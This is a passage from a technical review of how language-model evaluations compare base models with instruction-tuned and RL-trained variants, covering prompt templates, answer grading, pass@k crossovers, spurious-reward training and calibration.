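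When the researchers kept the template but allowed longer replies, Llama 3 scored 77.7% without the documents and 80.8% with them, so most of the template's apparent harm came from the length limit. Truncated replies also made up 54% of Llama 2's errors without documents and 69% with fourteen documents.

Other evaluations omit chat templates altogether. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models in its experiments, typically substantially. The paper omits the template, even for models that earlier work had tested with one. That choice is reasonable for its setup, but the lower accuracy with the template doesn't show that the models are less capable in conversation.

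### Extracting and grading written answers

A program that grades written answers can fail to find the answer or fail to compare it properly with the correct one. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, using 36 instruction-tuned models and 15 tests. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and searched for that pattern. For comparison, they also had a large language model judge whether each reply was correct. Its judgements matched 97.5% of 3,212 human labels.

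Llama 3 70B used the wrong format in more than 60% of its answers to mathematics problems. Grading by pattern matching put its score 30.4 points too low and moved it down about 13 places in the ranking. Qwen 3 32B usually followed the format on multiple-choice tests, but the extracted text often didn't match the answer key, which lowered its score by 23.8 points and moved it down about 18 places. The Gemma 3 models lost almost no points on the same tests and moved up as other models fell.

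The study covers only tuned models, so it doesn't measure bias between base and tuned variants. But if one search pattern can affect two tuned models' scores so differently, it is unlikely to affect a base model and a tuned model equally. A program that takes the last number would mark a correct answer wrong if a base model went on to write a new question. A tuned model is more likely to stop, but it may put the answer inside an explanation that the program cannot parse.

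### Base models that outscored their tuned versions

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most striking results in favour of base models. The study covered 16 open-weight models, in eight pairs of base and tuned variants, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It measured pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. The datasets were GSM8K, Math-500, Math-Perturb Hard (altered Math-500 problems) and MedCalc (medical calculations).

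The tuned Llama 3 70B scored 32.67 points below its base model on GSM8K when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding eight examples nearly closed the gap. The table gives the results for five of the pairs.

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
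| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns. The results in the table also suggest a problem with the test. Without examples, the tuned Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Kimi K2 is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, and it scored 95.8% with eight examples. Something in the setup without examples probably made the larger tuned models score below their ability.

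One possible cause is the output format. The prompt for tuned models required JSON, a structured data format, with the reasoning in one field and the answer in another. Software then tried to repair malformed output. Base models could write freely, and a small language model extracted their answers.

The sampling methods also differed. For a base model, the researchers took the 20 most probable first tokens and completed an answer from each by always choosing the most probable next token, which guaranteed 20 different openings. For a tuned model, they drew 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature $T$ controls how random each token choice is by raising the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. At 0.05 that power is 20, so a token twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable. Most of the tuned model's 20 answers would therefore have been nearly identical.

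Pass@20 favours varied attempts, because one success in 20 is enough. The study therefore compares a base model that gets 20 varied attempts with a tuned model that gets something closer to one, so it cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of sampling. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They asked whether base models with stronger sampling could match tuned ones, and left testing both with the same sampling to future work. Their results support the narrower claim that base models can match tuned ones when given stronger sampling, at least for GSM8K.

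On Math-500, the outcome depended heavily on the grader. A standard grading program put the base version of Qwen3 14B 10.8 points ahead of the tuned version, but another program, Math-Verify, reduced the lead to 0.8. For Qwen3 8B, a lead of 12.4 points disappeared. The tuned Kimi K2 was 0.4 points ahead with one grader and 0.4 behind with the other.

Both programs make mistakes. In one case that the researchers checked by hand, Math-Verify failed to recognise that two ways of typesetting one quarter represent the same number. In another, both programs rejected the answer "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets.

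The results for small models are more reliable. The tuned Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters beat its base version on Math-500 by 38.2 points with one grader and 30.6 with the other. Since the sampling method favoured base models, the tuned model's lead is probably real, though differences in answer extraction may have affected the size of the lead.

The MedCalc results are not reliable enough to use. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories. The base Qwen3 0.6B with one worked example has the same scores in all seven categories as the base Qwen3 8B with none. These matches suggest a copying error in the tables.

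### Practice on the test's format

Even with the same prompt and grader, one model may have been trained more on the kind of task being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems to pretraining. This differs from leaking the test questions into the training data, because none of the added material comes from the benchmark itself.

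Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe putting instruction data into pretraining. To compare models trained with the same amount of computing power, they fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining. Scores start to rise above chance at $c_e$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast accuracy grows beyond that point. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

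The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. The training also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21.

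Practising on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may well teach some mathematics as well as the test format, so the equal GSM8K scores do not prove that the older models were equally good at mathematics before the extra training. The evidence from MMLU is stronger because it includes a comparison without any extra training. Turning MMLU into a cloze test made the newer models' lead small and statistically insignificant. Adding lettered options to ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring, produced a lead where there had been none. This suggests that the newer models were mainly better at answering lettered questions, not that they knew more.

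The same idea applies to base and tuned variants, since instruction tuning often includes practice at answering test-like questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 base and tuned models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks' training questions before testing them on that benchmark. The average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from a Kendall's τ of 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

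Variants of the same model also ranked closer together after the same fine-tuning. On Natural Questions Open, which asks for short factual answers, the base Qwen2.5 14B ranked 2nd and its tuned version 24th when tested directly. After the fine-tuning, they ranked 3rd and 4th. The form of the tuned model's answers probably caused much of the original gap, since a little fine-tuning is unlikely to have restored so much lost knowledge.

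Suitable practice data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that a model's score on Math-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which set of 1,000 practice examples they used. They developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question by reinforcement learning. It then answers each test question 32 times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so this stage uses the test questions but not the answer key.

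Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after all the models had practised. The base model's published score came from Liu and colleagues, who had found that its score on Math-500 ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the prompt, so the published score could easily have been too low.

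A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and extra mathematics pretraining gave a similar result. It originally scored 0.6% on Math-500, against 50.0% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. After practice, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap shrank from about 49 points to about 6. These changes are only approximate because the original scores came from another paper with its own test settings.

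Even after practice, the versions DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a stronger model can add reasoning ability beyond familiarity with a test.

The method trains the models on the test questions, which could reward memorisation. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained on half of Math-500 and tested on the other half, and the two sets of scores were nearly the same. The method has a more basic limitation, because a score after practice shows what a model can do with a modest amount of further training. Someone who wants to use the model as it is needs the score without practice, and Zhang and colleagues recommend direct testing for that purpose. For example, the Llama model that scored 0.6% was of little use for mathematics with the original prompt, however quickly it could improve.

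### Designing a fair comparison

Any single prompt favours either the base model or the tuned one. A fair comparison therefore needs to test both variants twice, once with the best reasonable format for each and once with the same format for both.

The best format for a base model is often a plain prompt with several worked examples, graded by answer probabilities or a carefully extracted written answer. For a tuned model, it is usually the chat template and a written answer, with enough room to finish. The exceptions described above are large enough that a tester should try several formats, and about the same number for each variant to avoid favouring one. The tester should choose between formats using separate practice questions, because picking the one that scores highest on the test itself would inflate the result.

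Results from a common format show how much of the gap remains when both variants are given the same prompt, but they should not be the only results reported. If Liu and colleagues had chosen the R1 template as their common format, they would have concluded that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not do mathematics.

The tester should keep everything else the same for both variants, including the sampling method, temperature, number of attempts and grader. The length limit should be high enough to avoid cutting off either variant's replies. The tester should also publish the share of replies from which the grader could extract a clear answer, and check some of the failures by hand. If a second grader changes the gap as much as it did for Qwen3 14B, the first grader's figure is not a reliable measure of the difference between the variants.

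*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how well Qwen2.5 models' preferences between answers match a reference ranking. It uses a plain prompt for both base and tuned models in its main experiments, then repeats the measurement with the chat template. The tuned model matched the ranking better at every size in both formats. However, the tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters preferred the right answers by a much larger margin with the template. A reader can therefore be fairly confident about which variant did better, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

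## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the number of attempts allowed

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. When testers allow hundreds of attempts, however, the base model sometimes solves more problems than its RL-trained version. Researchers disagree about whether this means the training adds no new ability. Some of the reported gains at the first attempt are doubtful because the base models' reported scores were too low.

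### Counting success over several attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A tester could have the model write exactly k answers to each problem, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected more answers than that and used the estimate

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

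Here $M$ is the number of problems, $n$ is the number of answers the model writes to each one (at least $k$), and $c_i$ is how many of its answers to problem $i$ are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$, and in $\binom{n-c_i}{k}$ of them every answer is wrong. The fraction is therefore the probability that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong.

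Suppose a model solves a problem in one of ten attempts. The estimate of pass@5 for that problem is $1-126/252$, or 50%. A simpler formula, $1-(1-c_i/n)^k$, gives 41%. Chen and colleagues advise against it because its estimates are too low on average.

The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two variants. Suppose that, on a test of 100 problems, a base model has a 0.2 probability of solving each of 80 problems per attempt, an RL-trained variant has a 0.9 probability on each of 60, and neither ever solves the rest. With one attempt, the base model scores 16% and the RL-trained variant 54%. The base model takes the lead at seven attempts, and by 20 it reaches about 79%, while the RL-trained variant stays at about 60%.

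Pass@1 measures how often a single reply is correct, while pass@k measures how often at least one of k replies is correct, which helps a user only if they can tell which one is right. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's programming model Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one answer. With 100 answers and a set of tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When the answer was chosen by highest average log-probability per token instead of by the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of 100 attempts depended on being able to check them.

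The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one small Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Unequal sampling settings, like those in Munjal and colleagues' comparison, can therefore determine the result.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

Most of the research on this question uses a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer's reward $r_i$ is converted into

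$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve some of the time.

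In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this is all such training achieves. Their mathematics experiments tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. The base and trained models received the same zero-shot prompt, were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

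The RL-trained models led at one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had instruction tuning or other post-training.

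A model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing ones more often. Wang and Heckel's finding that DeepSeek's versions kept their lead after every model had practised is consistent with this conclusion.

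Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves and tested it during training. The table shows its scores on Math-500 and on 821 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | Math-500, pass@1 | Math-500, pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
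| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Nearly all the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over the same 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so by then the model was mostly improving on problems it had trained on.

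Some results in the same paper fit its conclusion less well. Models trained with six versions of the method all scored slightly above the base model on Math-500 at 256 attempts, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Three of the six were also slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. These differences amount to a few problems, but the base model did not overtake the trained models on every test.

### Lucky guesses

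A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random from this range would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but $c_i$ counts only correct answers whose reasoning is also correct. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check the reasoning for each answer several times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

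Wen and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on Math-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model solved problems correctly within a few tries. The RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues think is because DAPO was trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

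Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. Among GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six problems and the RL-trained model for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the base model's gain on the AIME at high numbers of attempts, but they do not explain every case in which a base model overtakes its RL-trained version.

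### Longer training

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, suggested that earlier work had used too few training steps and often a single subject. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested the ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with the training data of DeepScaleR, another source of RL-trained models. ProRL did better than its starting model at one attempt but fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Training raised the success rate on some problems and lowered it on others. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 attempts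 and the other in none.

A model can thus learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run, and pass@k shows only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), separates the gains from the losses. It reports that a fair number of problems the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. Training only on the group of problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score, while training on easier groups could lower it.

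"Outside the base model's reach" is a matter of degree, though. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The base model could probably already solve some of the newly solvable problems, but very rarely. An improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in ten is still a large gain for users.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model fail at problems it could solve earlier in training. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) follows 150 problems through a training run, with 320 attempts per problem. After 50 steps the model could solve 91 of them, but by step 275 it had lost 33 of those and gained none. The later snapshot still failed on all 33 when given up to 2,048 attempts at each. On 33 comparable problems that it could still solve, it succeeded within 64 attempts.

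### How often the curves really cross

Two models' pass@k curves can cross by chance. The estimates for different values of k come from the same answers, so a base model's lead over a wide range of k may come from only a few problems. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can solve. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the drop is a difference of one problem.

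Yang set a stricter standard, counting a crossover only if the RL-trained model was significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one on the same problems. Only one of nine public models narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as their main evidence. Yang tested them on a different set of 1,000 problems, so the result does not directly contradict the earlier one, but it makes the crossovers look less certain.

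The length limit also made a large difference. A limit of 8,000 tokens per answer cut off 30.6% of the answers from one base model and 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, its RL-trained version, which lowered the base model's score enough to hide the crossover. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but not significantly. At 32,000 tokens, when few answers from either model were cut off, the crossover was significant.

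With the longer limit and the 1,060 competition problems, Yang found significant crossovers for DeepScaleR and ProRL, both with 1.5 billion parameters. Two RL-trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

The losses came from a small minority of problems. Among those the base model could solve, 2% to 3% had a success rate of zero after training because the model kept repeating one wrong answer. Most of these stayed unsolved even when the model was given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Success rates on other problems of the same difficulty rose several-fold, so hard problems benefited on average. A few large losses can still outweigh many gains when k is high. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of being solved in 256 attempts. If training lowers the 1% to 0.01%, the 92% falls to 2.5%.

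Yang also trained several models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version with only supervised training stayed ahead throughout. So crossovers happen, at least in small models, but they are smaller and less general than the first graphs suggested.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

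The improvement at one attempt can also be misleading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some unrelated to whether its answers were correct. The model scored 49.4% on Math-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on Math-500 (points) |
|---|---:|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | 27.1 |
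| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that these scores reflect. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little from the spurious rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, rewarding anything other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

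Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in about 65% of its answers, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share was above 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a complete switch to code would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. That is about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have changed as well.

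Training with random rewards can still push a model in a consistent direction. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a later version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit favours whatever the model was already likely to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a much simpler case, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO moved towards the option that the base model was more likely to choose, while a standard method did not.

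This explanation is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two others. One is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each Math-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that stronger models gain from random rewards whatever their family. Some researchers have found such gains outside Qwen and consider the bias in GRPO too small to matter. The experiments used different prompts, settings and models, so they do not settle the question.

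### Base scores that were too low

Some of these gains may not require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on Math-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That is nearly as much as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards, and it is consistent with the large effects of chat templates on the same model.

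In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of them reported a much lower score for the model before training than Qwen's own reports or standardised tests did. Some of the trained models scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Likely causes include unsuitable prompts, temperatures and length limits, or programs that failed to find the answer in the text.

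For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math-500, they put the starting score at 64.3%, while Shao and colleagues reported 49.4%. Two other research groups had found 63.6% and 64.8%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained to put its answers in a box scores about a point below that starting score.

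These smaller gains are rough estimates because they compare scores from different test setups. A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a post by the same three researchers, pointed out that a better setup might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains intact. The researchers agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be best, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their evidence shows that the published gains are unreliable but does not establish the true gains.

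The 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues did retest many models in one setup. Reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It helped Qwen2.5-Math base models more, but their results were often still below those of Qwen's instruction-tuned versions.

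Chance was a large part of the problem. When only the random seed changed, pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs. The variation was largest on the smallest tests, such as AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of that size. A gain of a few points from a single run, measured against a base model with a poorly chosen prompt, is almost no evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning.

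### Larger models

Nearly all the experiments above used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, because training larger ones is expensive. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. This model learned from fewer examples than a version with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher level of performance. The paper describes an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, and then a long phase in which it became more reliable within that range. If other large models follow the same pattern, both sides of the argument have described part of the same process.

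AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had been open for many years. Those systems combine large models with other kinds of training and long searches, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear. But the proofs are a good reason not to treat a crossover in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. Pass@k also has practical value in mathematics, because a computer can check formal proofs and one success among thousands of attempts is enough.

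## Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy

Most users get a single answer and can't check it, so they need the model's confidence to reliably indicate whether the answer is right. Post-training often makes confidence less reliable, even when accuracy stays the same or improves.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Testers can measure confidence by reading the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, asking the model to state a percentage, or sampling many answers and counting how often the most common one appears. These methods can give different results, so a calibration figure applies only to the method that produced it.

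The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. The table shows an invented model that answers 100 questions.

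| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 |

The error is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 12.5 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two.

This model got 68 questions right. A variant that got the same questions right but reported 99% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 31 points. A variant that reported 68% every time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. AUROC covers what ECE misses by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence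 than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### GPT-4 and later models

In 2023 OpenAI compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU. It grouped the answer choices A to D by the probability each version gave them, then plotted those probabilities against the share of choices in each group that were correct. The base model's probabilities were close to calibrated, and post-training made their calibration much worse. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in calibration.

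Other models show the same pattern. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) reports a higher expected calibration error for every post-trained model than for its base model. In larger models, the accuracy gap between the variants shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained. However, the base models needed worked examples in the prompt to reach their best calibration, and the large ones were much worse calibrated without them.

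In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer pairs of base and tuned models, where the tuned model is the released chat model after all its post-training. They also tested the tuned models with the plain prompt used for the base models, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat template.

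| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
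| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points to the calibration error and the template added another 2.7, so the template explains only a small part of the increase. Gemma 3 27B comes closest to the GPT-4 result, since its accuracy rose by only 1.5 points while its calibration error more than doubled.

### Why next-token training calibrates a model

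Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to report their confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this calibration is a by-product of the pretraining objective, which penalises any miscalibration that the model could easily correct.

Suppose that on a certain group of questions a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. If $q$ is the probability it gives to that answer, its average loss on this choice is

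$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $q=0.6$. The model could therefore predict text better just by being less confident on these questions. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during long pretraining.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The rest of their argument is less certain, because they assume that pretraining finds all the improvements that are easy to learn and that these adjustments are easy to learn. They support both assumptions with experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

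A reward for correct answers favours complete certainty, even when the calibrated level of confidence is lower. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model's first choice is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer scores one point. A model that gives its first choice 60% of the time, which is the calibrated level, averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points per question. If it always gives its first choice, it averages 0.60. The penalty in RLHF for moving away from the reference model limits this drift towards certainty, but it does not directly reward calibration.

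Preference training can also make a model overconfident. Xiao and colleagues describe a "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the human raters did. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice tests, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right. Reward models may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research in which these models favoured confident answers regardless of correctness.

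Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested the explanation by training Qwen3-4B three ways on the same data. Supervised training lowered its average ECE over seven tasks from 16.3 points to 3.4 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement from supervised training might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

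### Calibration over meanings

Answer letters are convenient because each is a single token. A free answer can take many forms: "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing, but the model gives each its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning and define the model's confidence on a question $x$ as

$$c(x)=\max_k\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x),$$

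where $z$ is a complete answer, $p(z\mid x)$ is its probability, and $B$ assigns each answer to a group $k$. In practice, they sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. If 35 of them meant Paris, the model's confidence was 70%. They then checked whether the most common meaning was correct.

One theory predicts that a base model will be well calibrated when it can predict, before writing the first word, how often it would give each possible answer, even if it cannot identify the correct one. A model may well be able to do this for a question about a capital city, but not for a mathematics problem it has not yet worked through.

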